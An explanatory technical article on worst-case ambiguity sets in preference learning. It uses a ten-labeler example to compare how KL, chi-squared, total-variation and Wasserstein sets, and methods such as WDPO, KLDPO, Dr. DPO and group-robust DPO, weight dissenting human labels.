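# What worst-case ambiguity sets in preference learning assume about the people giving feedback

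## What is a worst-case ambiguity set, and where does it enter learning from human preferences?

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then adjust it so that its responses suit the people who will use it. Much of the evidence for this adjustment comes from labelers (many papers call them annotators), who read a prompt and two model responses and mark which response is better. Preference learning means fitting a model to many such marks. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

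Preference labels are imperfect evidence because labelers get tired, disagree with one another, and may differ from the people who later use the model. Many researchers therefore define an ambiguity set, also called an uncertainty set, which contains the possibilities they want to account for, such as all label distributions close to the recorded one. They then train the model to do as well as possible under the worst possibility in the set. Choosing what goes into the set amounts to assuming that labelers make mistakes, that some of them lie, that some have needs the majority does not share, or that there were too few of them.

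### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a user writes that work has been stressful and asks for advice. One reply consoles the user, and another recommends setting priorities and talking to the manager. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to illustrate how a model trained on one population can disappoint another. Now suppose ten people compare the two replies, and eight choose the consoling one while two choose the practical one.

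To turn such counts into a training signal, researchers usually adopt the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a numerical reward and derives the probability of a choice from the difference of two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $\succ$ means "preferred to", $r$ is the reward function, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The log-odds of a choice equal the reward difference. Eight choices to two give odds of 4 to 1, so the consoling reply's reward is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ higher than the practical one's. Only differences in reward have meaning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) fitted such rewards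 to human comparisons of short clips from video games and simulated robots. It likened the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points predicts how often one player beats another.

In practice a neural network $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, computes the reward. Developers choose $\phi$ to minimize the reward-model loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

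where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $y_w$ the response that the labeler chose, $y_l$ the one that the labeler passed over, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. At the fitted gap of 1.39, each of the eight majority labels contributes a loss of $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$, and each of the two others $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$. The two are dissenting labels: they contradict what the current model predicts, and so their loss is high.

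The reward then steers the language model. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, $\pi$, because it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every response. They look for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, training would push the model toward unusual responses on which the reward estimate is unreliable.

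Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has a known solution, $\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

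The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and differences are all that Bradley-Terry needs. Putting the expression into the reward-model loss yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, on the comparisons themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

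where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the recorded comparisons and $s_\theta(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the reward that the policy implies for a response $y$, without the term that cancels.

The known solution also shows how much the trained model can depend on two labels out of ten. If the reference model was equally likely to give either reply, the trained model favors the consoling one by $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1. For $\beta = 1$ that is 4 to 1, the same split as among the labelers. For $\beta = 0.1$ it is about a million to one, so the model almost never gives the practical reply.

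### What ordinary training already assumes

None of this is robust in the technical sense, but it does make assumptions about the labelers. It assumes that a single reward function $r$ represents everyone and that, given $r$, each label is an independent random draw, like the toss of a weighted coin. Under these assumptions, a gap of 1.39 means that any labeler picks the practical reply with probability 0.2, so two dissenters in ten is the expected number and chance is enough to explain them. If the same ten people were asked again, different ones might dissent.

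The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that noise fades as the gap in reward grows, so it predicts almost no dissent when one response is far better. Christiano and colleagues found that implausible, since people make some errors however easy the question is, and assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random. In the ten-person example, if one answer in ten is a coin flip, the remaining answers must favor the consoling reply by 5 to 1 to produce the observed 80%. The same labels then imply a reward gap of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ instead of 1.39.

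A shared reward function also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists both cycles and differences between labelers among the ways real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry assumption.

Training continues without warning when the assumption fails. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where labelers belong to groups with different preferences. If $\eta(u)$ is the share of labels from group $u$ and $p_u$ is that group's probability of choosing $y_1$, the pooled data follow the average $\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$, and the reward-model loss is lowest where the model reproduces that average. Suppose eight of the ten would always want consolation and two would always want a plan. The average is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$, so the fitted gap is again 1.39, although none of the ten now chooses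 consolation with probability 0.8. The paper also proves a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward and a distinctive group's own reward, and this bound rises as the group's share of the data falls.

### Three readings of two dissenting labels

The two people who chose the practical reply may have misclicked, hurried, or misread the prompt, and on reflection they might side with the other eight. A developer who believes this should give their two labels little weight.

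Labelers may instead be manipulating the system. For example, they may want the model to sound colder than users like, and report whatever moves it in that direction. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that labelers can have a reason to do this. Fitting one reward to pooled comparisons ranks responses by how often each beats the alternatives on average. This is a voting rule called the Borda count, under which voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. A developer who suspects manipulation should limit how far any small number of labels can shift the result.

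The two may instead have different needs from the others, and talking to the manager might help them when kind words don't. In that case the labels are accurate, and a model that never gives the practical reply fails one user in five.

In all three cases the dataset contains one prompt, two replies, and ten marks split eight to two. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is not given to the model, and they write it as a variable $z$. It can include a lapse of attention, a labeler's identity, or a concealed motive. Training depends only on the average of the choices over $z$, so it cannot distinguish a slip from a need when both produce the same average. Richer data may separate some of the interpretations, but a method that works from these ten marks has to assume one.

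*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After setting aside pairs on which the labelers reported only ties or slight preferences, the researchers counted real disagreement over which response was better in 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Differences over how long a reply should be played a part in 38% of the sampled cases from the first dataset and 44% from the second. Errors in the responses, which one labeler may notice and another miss, played a part in 14% and 24%. These results are evidence against treating all disagreement as noise. They are weaker evidence about motives, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the examples and agreed with each other only moderately. None of their ten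 categories covers deliberate misreporting, which reading the examples would be unlikely to reveal anyway.

### A game against an imagined adversary

The mathematics of worst cases comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of a seller who must choose how much stock to order while knowing only the mean and the variance of demand. Scarf looked for the order that does best under the least favorable distribution with that mean and variance. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) generalizes the idea:

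$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big]$$

The learner chooses parameters $\theta$. The loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ measures how badly those parameters do on a data point $z$, which here is a prompt, two responses and a label. $\mathcal{P}$ is the ambiguity set, and $P$ is one distribution in it.

Kuhn and colleagues describe the formula as a game. The learner first commits to $\theta$. A fictitious adversary then sees $\theta$ and picks the distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ that maximizes the expected loss. Anticipating this, the learner chooses the $\theta$ with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Using the formula doesn't require believing that the adversary exists, so a researcher who thinks the labelers are honest but careless can use the same formula as one who fears sabotage.

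Modern ambiguity sets are often balls around the data:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{P : D(P, P_0) \le \rho\}$$

$P_0$ is the reference distribution, usually the recorded data, $D$ is a measure of the difference between distributions, and $\rho$ is the radius. At $\rho = 0$ the adversary can only choose $P_0$, and the problem reduces to ordinary training. A large radius admits distributions that no one would meet in practice, and the learner gives up some performance to guard against them. Kuhn and colleagues note that the radius can shrink toward zero as data accumulate, provided that the data converge to the truth. That condition can fail when the data come from people. More labels will average out random slips, but if one labeler in five is always hostile, they will not remove the resulting bias.

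### Where the worst case enters preference learning

In the most direct use, the adversary alters the data. Researchers take the recorded preferences as $P_0$ and hedge against shifts away from them. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this to how engineers hedge a controller against errors in their model of a machine. Xu and colleagues put the DPO loss into the min-max formula and let the adversary shift the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) object in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that this protects against improbable prompts and responses, which developers control well enough. Their adversary may change only the probability $p$ that labelers prefer one given response to the other, within the limit $(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the recorded share.

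For the ten people $q = 0.8$, and a radius of 0.25 lets $p$ range from 0.6 to 1. Against a model that favors the consoling reply, the adversary picks 0.6, as if four people had dissented. The learner's best response is a reward gap of $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ instead of 1.39. The limit on $p$ does not depend on why the share might be wrong. Kim and colleagues supply a reason by describing preference labels as persistently noisy and counting human subjectivity as one source of the noise, alongside mistakes by automated judges.

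The adversary can also choose among groups of people. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from data that record which of $K$ groups each label came from, and minimize

$$\max_{g}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_g) = \max_{\alpha\in\Delta_K}\sum_{g=1}^{K}\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_g)$$

$\mathcal{D}_g$ is the data from group $g$, and $\Delta_K$ contains every way of dividing a total weight of one among the groups. The two sides are equal because the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. This set has no radius and includes every mixture of the groups, however rare a group was in the data. If the eight and the two are separate groups and the model must treat them alike, the worst group's loss is smallest at a reward gap of zero, where neither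 reply has the advantage. Ramesh and colleagues reduce the conflict by adding the group's identity to the prompt, so that the model can console one group and advise the other. With or without this addition, they assume that the two labels express a real preference.

A worst case over reward functions takes the recorded labels as given and allows for error in the reward that developers infer from them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, fit a reward to the comparisons, draw a confidence set around it, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set. They assume one true reward function and labels that follow Bradley-Terry, so the set covers only the uncertainty that comes from limited data. To illustrate with a textbook 95% interval, if the consoling reply is chosen eight times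 and the practical one twice, the reward gap could be anywhere from about −0.16 to 2.94. Because the gap could be negative, a pessimistic developer who takes the practical reply as the baseline would not yet switch to the consoling one. With eighty choices against twenty, the interval narrows to between 0.90 and 1.88, and the switch is safe.

The members of the set can also represent different people. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate a separate reward function for each group and train the policy to maximize the lowest group's reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also starts with a reward function for every user, and places an ambiguity set over the distribution of those functions. However, it proves that its objective depends on that distribution only through the average reward, so differences between users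 that cancel out in the average do not affect it. Collecting a million comparisons would shrink the confidence set of Zhu and colleagues almost to a point, but it would not bring the reward functions of the eight and the two any closer together.

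## What can each kind of ambiguity set imagine changing about the people?

A robust method can protect only people whose choices match some distribution in its ambiguity set. The distance measure $D$ determines which distributions the set can include at all. Xu and colleagues offer two methods, Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) and KLDPO, for preferences that vary with region, demographics, language and cultural trends. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* gives three reasons why labelers and later users may differ: labelers vary among themselves, the sample leaves some people out, and preferences drift over time. A set that covers one of these changes may exclude another.

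### Reweighting, replacing and moving comparisons

A KL ball contains the distributions $P$ for which

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{P_0(z)}\le\rho$$

If $P$ gives some probability to a comparison $z$ that has none under $P_0$, the sum is infinite and no radius admits $P$. The chi-squared divergence, which averages $(P(z)/P_0(z)-1)^2$ over $P_0$, imposes the same restriction. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2025) explicitly require in their definition that $P$ put no weight where $P_0$ has none. So when $P_0$ is the recorded data, the adversary can only reweight recorded comparisons.

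With eight votes for the consoling reply and two for the practical one, an adversary with a KL radius of 0.105 can raise the dissenters' share from two in ten to four in ten. At a radius of $\log 5\approx1.61$, it can put all the weight on the two dissenters. If all ten people had chosen the consoling reply, no radius would produce any dissenters. The set therefore leaves out people who weren't asked, unless someone with similar preferences happened to answer. In theory the set is a little less limited, because Xu and colleagues center it on the distribution that generated the data, which under Bradley-Terry gives either choice some probability, but a training algorithm has only the sample.

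Total-variation distance is $\tfrac12\sum_z|P(z)-P_0(z)|$. At a radius of 0.2, the adversary can replace a fifth of the data with anything, including prompts that no labeler saw. The set therefore covers feedback from people missing from the data, but also many other changes. The replacement could be questions from users in another country, or random text with the worse reply marked as better, and total variation treats both as equally far from the original data.

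Wasserstein distance charges for how far the data move. If $\gamma$ describes how much probability goes from each comparison $z$ to each comparison $z'$, and $d(z,z')$ is the cost of that move, then

$$W_p(P,P_0)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

By choosing $d$, the researcher decides which people count as close to the labelers. In *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), reversing a label adds 1 to $d$, changing a prompt adds half the squared distance between the numerical representations of the old and new prompts, and the responses cannot change.

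The table applies the four distances to the ten labelers. Its last row uses $p=1$ and a cost of 1 for reversing a label.

| Distance | Radius that turns two dissenters in ten into four | Radius that adds two dissenters to a unanimous ten | Distance to a population that shares no comparison with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.105 | none is large enough | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 0.25 | none is large enough | infinite |
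| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1, the maximum |
| Wasserstein | 0.2 | 0.2 | depends on the cost of changing prompts and responses |

The last column matters for the claim about regions and demographics. Sahu and Wells open with a drawing that puts a deployed model's users in a separate region of preference space from the people who supplied the training data. They then build methods on Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared sets. If the comparisons were as fully separated as the drawing shows, the KL and chi-squared sets would exclude those users at every radius. Real populations probably overlap more, in which case reweighting can help.

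### Total variation inside a batch

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, build their method on the total-variation ball. They mention that human preferences may drift, but their stated goal is a model that keeps its performance when the prompts change. To train the reward model, their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It draws a batch of $n$ recorded comparisons and computes the loss $\ell_i$ of each.
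2. It finds the weights $q_i$ that make $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$ as large as possible while staying within total-variation distance $\rho$ of equal weights.
3. It updates the reward model on the weighted loss.

The researchers use another worst case when they train the policy. The algorithm draws prompts from the data, has the current policy answer them, and gives more weight to the prompts with the lowest reward after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They also apply the three steps to the DPO loss.

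Step 2 allows fewer changes than the ball in the theory. The adversary can only reweight comparisons already in the batch, so it loses the power to replace data, which set total variation apart from KL. The researchers trained reward models with 16 comparisons per device. With a batch of that size and a radius of 0.2, the adversary can take all the weight from the three comparisons with the lowest losses and a fifth of the weight from the next one. It moves all of this to the comparison with the highest loss, raising that comparison's weight from 0.0625 to 0.2625. In the policy stage, the adversary cannot change labels, since the reward model already stands in for everyone who gave them. The convergence theorem for that stage also assumes that every prompt has some minimum probability $\nu$ in the source data, so its guarantee does not cover topics that never come up there. The number of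 samples it requires grows at least as fast as $1/\nu^2$.

The measured benefits for reward models are small. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, a model with 2 billion parameters averaged 72.3% with ordinary training and 72.9% with robust training at a radius of 0.2, with standard errors of about half a point. The average fell to 61.0% at a radius of 0.4 and 46.4% at 1.0. Mandal and colleagues attribute the decline to the very large class of shifts that such radii allow. A more concrete cause may be that, at a radius of 1.0, the algorithm trains on only the highest-loss comparison in each batch of 16. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary training scored 79.3% and the best robust version scored 78.8%.

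The paper also reports that accuracy on mathematical problems rose from 47.7% to 71.1% in a single run at a radius of 0.4. Over five runs at the same radius, accuracy on the reasoning tasks as a whole fell from 66.8% to 52.1%.

Robust DPO did better. With the 7-billion-parameter model and a radius of 0.4, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 80.6% on one unfamiliar dataset and from 67.7% to 72.1% on another. It also rose from 69.5% to 71.5% on test data from the same source as the training data, a gain that protection against a shift cannot explain. Perhaps the reweighting also helps by focusing training on comparisons the model still gets wrong. None of the tests groups people by where they live or who they are, so the results provide no evidence about regional differences.

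### Wasserstein DPO step by step

Xu and colleagues cannot search the Wasserstein ball directly, because they have samples only from its center. They rely instead on a known approximation for $p=2$ and small radii:

$$\max_{W_2(P,P_n)\le\rho_n}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\ell(z;\theta)]\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i;\theta)+\rho_n\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2}$$

$P_n$ is the recorded sample of $n$ comparisons. The gradient $\nabla_z\ell$ gives the direction in which a small change to a comparison raises the loss fastest, and its length gives the rate. An adversary with a small budget moves the comparisons in those directions, so the extra loss is roughly the budget times the typical rate. For each batch, WDPO computes the ordinary DPO loss, differentiates it with respect to the data, adds the penalty, and updates the policy to reduce the sum. Differentiating twice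 takes a lot of computation, and Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO on their largest model.

They had to make two changes to get this to work on text. A language model receives text as whole numbers, one per token (a word or a piece of one), and a loss has no gradient with respect to whole numbers, so they differentiate with respect to the output of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. The square root was also too noisy on the small batches each processor handles, so they replaced it with a separate penalty for every comparison, $\rho_o\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2$. They justify this by noting that $\sqrt{x}\le x$ when $x\ge1$, so the new penalty is an upper bound on the old one when the squared gradient norm is at least 1. When it is below 1, the new penalty is smaller than the old one.

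After these changes, the adversary is weaker than the one in the stated set, which can change labels as well as text. Write $m=s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)$ for the margin by which the policy favors the chosen response. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_z\ell=-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_z m$$

The first factor is the probability the model gives to the opposite choice. The second measures how much the margin changes when the vectors for the prompt and the responses change slightly. The label determines which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, and no step of the algorithm swaps them. In effect, the adversary can reword the stressed worker's question and both replies, but it can't change any of the ten labelers' recorded choices.

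This fits differences in linguistic patterns, one item on Xu and colleagues' list, but it fits cultural differences less well. People in another region might read the same two replies and mostly choose the practical one. The stated set includes them if its radius is large enough, but the algorithm never accounts for them. The algorithm may still help them indirectly, if a policy whose margins vary less with wording also favors the consoling reply less strongly.

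KLDPO reweights the recorded comparisons in each batch according to their losses, using a rule described in the next section. It doesn't reverse labels either, so it can give the two dissenters more influence but can't create a dissenter in a unanimous batch.

### Populations made of reward models

Xu and colleagues tested both methods in experiments that represented a population as a reward function and a change of population as a change in that function. They did not use labelers from different regions or demographic groups.

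In the first experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to rate texts for five emotions and combined its ratings for anger, $r_1$, and fear, $r_2$, into one reward, $r_\alpha=\alpha r_1+(1-\alpha)r_2$. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote two continuations of the first four tokens of each text. The researchers used the combined reward at $\alpha=0.1$, which is mostly fear, to generate preferences between the continuations. They then scored the models trained on these preferences across the range from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$. DPO did best near 0.1 and became much worse as anger gained weight. WDPO and KLDPO stayed roughly level and did better than DPO under the shift. The same pattern appeared when the researchers multiplied powers of the two ratings instead of adding them.

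Robust training can therefore limit the damage when users weigh two criteria differently from the labelers. But anger already had a weight of 0.1 in the training labels, so it presumably decided some of the comparisons, and a reweighting method could emphasize those. The experiment did not test users who care about something that played no part in the labels, which would have required a third emotion.

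The second experiment comes closer to that case. ArmoRM is a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives, such as honesty, verbosity and safety. Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on equal mixtures of two objectives and evaluated it on five, three of which they had not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. However, the five were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and an overall score, and most people want them all at once. Cultural differences can be harder to reconcile, because one group may prefer the reply that another rejects.

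The third experiment used ArmoRM's overall score to choose the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, trained models on those pairs, and tested the models on standard benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO raised the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 0.62 to 0.75. The score on MuSR, which tests reasoning over several steps, fell from 0.44 to 0.36, mostly because the model did worse on questions about where objects are and how to assign people to teams. These benchmarks test abilities using tasks with correct answers, so a higher score is little evidence about whether users in another country would like the model's replies.

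Even as a comparison of training methods, the result depends on the baseline. Jian and Yang also used ArmoRM preferences to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, with plain DPO, but their procedure was different. The table shows their scores (last column) beside those of Xu and colleagues, all in percent.

| Benchmark | DPO | KLDPO | DPO with a different procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62 | 75 | 75.4 |
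| BBH | 50 | 51 | 51.1 |
| MATH | 3 | 22 | 19.5 |
| GPQA | 29 | 31 | 30.0 |
| MuSR | 44 | 36 | 38.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33 | 37 | 36.8 |

Plain DPO in the last column comes within three points of KLDPO on every benchmark. The two studies differ in data and settings, so the match may be partly luck, but it raises the possibility that KLDPO's large gains on IFEval and MATH reflect a poorly trained baseline. Xu and colleagues' own results also suggest this. When they trained their DPO model for two more passes through the data, its IFEval score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, a drop not much smaller than the 13-point gap between it and KLDPO.

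Jian and Yang also retested WDPO on preferences built from the emotion data. They sorted the texts into six groups by similarity and recorded accuracy for the worst group. When they shifted the reward function, WDPO raised that accuracy from 78.2% to 81.5% on one small model and lowered it from 81.4% to 79.7% on another. WDPO competes with their own method, which may have affected how well they tuned it. Their groups are clusters of texts, so these figures don't measure accuracy for groups of people either.

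Sahu and Wells likewise cite geography and demographics as their reason for expecting a shift. They reuse the emotion and ArmoRM tests and, to check transfer to a new domain, add one on a public dataset of judgments about helpful and harmless replies. None of these papers reports a direct test of the claim, which would mean training a model on labels from people in one region and evaluating it with people in another.

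### What the radius means

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) explains that, in the economic theory of decisions under ambiguity, the size of the set reflects both how little the decision-maker knows and how cautious the decision-maker is. The radius is therefore not always an estimate of how much users differ from labelers. One developer may choose a total-variation radius of 0.2 because a fifth of the labels look unrepresentative, while another may trust the labels and choose 0.2 out of caution, and both would end up with the same model.

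The theory behind the Wasserstein penalty gives the radius $\rho_n$ a definite meaning. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as much data halves it. This is the usual rate for sampling error, but a lasting difference between two populations does not shrink with more data. Suppose 20% of the labelers' population prefers the practical reply and 50% of the users do. If distance is the share of labels that would have to change, it is 0.3 however many labels the developer collects. A radius of exactly $1/\sqrt n$ would cover the users with 11 labels and exclude them with 12. A larger constant delays this cutoff, but collecting enough labels from the same labelers still excludes the users.

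Kim and colleagues likewise doubt that more data will remove the uncertainty in human preference. If they are right, the part of the radius that concerns preferences should stay fixed as the data grows.

The main convergence theorem of Xu and colleagues does hold the radius fixed, but it bounds the distance between the policy learned from $n$ comparisons and the best policy for the chosen set. The bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells later proved the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for robust methods, including WDPO and KLDPO. These results show how quickly a method approaches the best policy for its set, and they would hold even if the set contained none of the eventual users. The theorem of Xu and colleagues also requires every distribution in the set to produce comparisons that vary in all the features the model uses. A population that asks about only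 one subject could violate that condition.

In practice, the researchers tune $\rho_o$. For WDPO, Xu and colleagues used values from 50 to 100 in the emotion experiment and from 0.005 to 0.01 with the larger LLaMA models. This coefficient multiplies a squared gradient, whose scale depends on the model and its embeddings, so it has no fixed unit in terms of people. The larger values therefore don't imply that the first population was thousands of times more uncertain than the second.

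KLDPO uses a fixed temperature instead of a set radius. The temperature controls how strongly the loss affects the weights. This resembles what Bariletto and colleagues call a soft constraint, where the adversary may choose any distribution but the penalty grows with its distance from the data. The distance the adversary moves, which is the implied radius, then depends on the current losses. If all the comparisons in a batch have the same loss, the weights stay equal and the implied radius is zero. The implied radius can therefore change from batch to batch while the people who gave the labels stay the same.

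The best radius also depends on the test dataset. In the DPO experiments of Mandal and colleagues, the smaller model did best at a radius of 0.8 on one unfamiliar dataset and 0.4 on the other, while the larger model did best at 0.4 and 1.0 respectively. The same labelers supplied the training data throughout, so the tuned radius cannot reflect those labelers alone.

Jian and Yang's design is easier to interpret because it has separate radii for group proportions, prompts and labels. The label radius is the largest share of recorded choices that the adversary may reverse. If all ten people chose the consoling reply and this radius is 0.2, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of $\log 4\approx1.39$, the same gap that ordinary training finds when two of the ten dissent. A developer could check the radius by asking people from the intended population to label a sample of the same pairs and counting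 how often their choices differ from the recorded ones. On the standard benchmarks, Jian and Yang used label radii between 0 and 0.05. The users in the example above, who differ by 0.3, would be far outside that range.

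## Do robust losses give dissenting labels more weight or less?

A KL ball around the recorded preferences contains distributions with more dissent than the data and distributions with less, and KLDPO moves toward those with more. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) build Dr. DPO on the same kind of ball. They also describe it as protection against the worst case, but it gives dissenting labels less weight than ordinary DPO does. A developer choosing between the two methods must decide whether the two people who picked the practical reply speak for users the data underrepresent or made a mistake.

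### Two sets of weights from one KL ball

In KLDPO, the adversary divides a total weight of one among the $n$ comparisons in a batch. It picks weights $p_i$ that make $\sum_i p_i\ell_i$ as large as possible while their KL divergence from equal weights stays at or below $\rho$. With a multiplier $\tau$ for the divergence limit and a multiplier $\mu$ for the total weight, the Lagrangian is

$$\sum_i p_i\ell_i+\tau\Big(\rho-\sum_i p_i\log(np_i)\Big)+\mu\Big(1-\sum_i p_i\Big)$$

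Its derivative with respect to $p_i$ is $\ell_i-\tau(\log(np_i)+1)-\mu$. Setting this to zero and solving for $p_i$ gives

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

so a comparison's weight grows exponentially with its loss. The multiplier $\tau$ is the temperature that Xu and colleagues fix in place of a radius.

Dr. DPO minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr.\,DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{h/\beta'}\big]$$

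Here $h=-\ell$ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded choice. The temperature $\beta'$ is separate from the $\beta$ in DPO. By the chain rule, the gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual losses, with weights

$$q_i=\frac{e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j/\beta'}}$$

The only difference from KLDPO is the minus sign in the exponent.

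Suppose a batch contains ten comparisons from different prompts. The policy agrees with eight of the labels, each at a loss of 0.3, and two labels dissent, each at a loss of 1.5. Ordinary DPO gives the two dissenters 20% of the weight. At a temperature of 1, KLDPO gives them

$$\frac{2e^{1.5}}{8e^{0.3}+2e^{1.5}}\approx 45\%$$

and Dr. DPO gives them

$$\frac{2e^{-1.5}}{8e^{-0.3}+2e^{-1.5}}\approx 7\%$$

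Both reweighted batches are within a KL divergence of 0.17 of the recorded batch, so a single ball contains both. The average loss is 0.54 with equal weights, 0.84 with KLDPO's weights and 0.38 with Dr. DPO's.

Lower temperatures make the weights more extreme. Xu and colleagues used values from 5 down to 0.005. At 0.01, which gave KLDPO its best IFEval score on the 8-billion-parameter model, a comparison gets about 22,000 times the weight of another whose loss is 0.1 lower. A single comparison can then dominate a batch, which is dangerous if its label is wrong. The bound Xu and colleagues prove on KLDPO's error shows the same sensitivity, because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss. They never deliberately flipped labels, so their experiments don't test how wrong labels affect KLDPO.

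### A best case described as a worst case

Wu and colleagues derive their loss from the problem

$$\max_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}[h]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(P,P_0)\le\eta'$$

where $\eta'$ is the radius. A higher log-likelihood means a better fit, so an adversary would minimize $h$. Maximizing it selects the distribution that the policy already fits best. Training then adjusts the policy to raise $h$ further, and the two players of the game want the same thing.

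A standard identity makes the contrast exact:

$$\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]=\max_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)\big\}$$

$$-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big]=\min_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\beta' D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)\big\}$$

The first line is the loss whose gradient has KLDPO's weights. This loss is a worst case with a penalty for distance. The second line is Dr. DPO's loss, a best case with the same kind of penalty.

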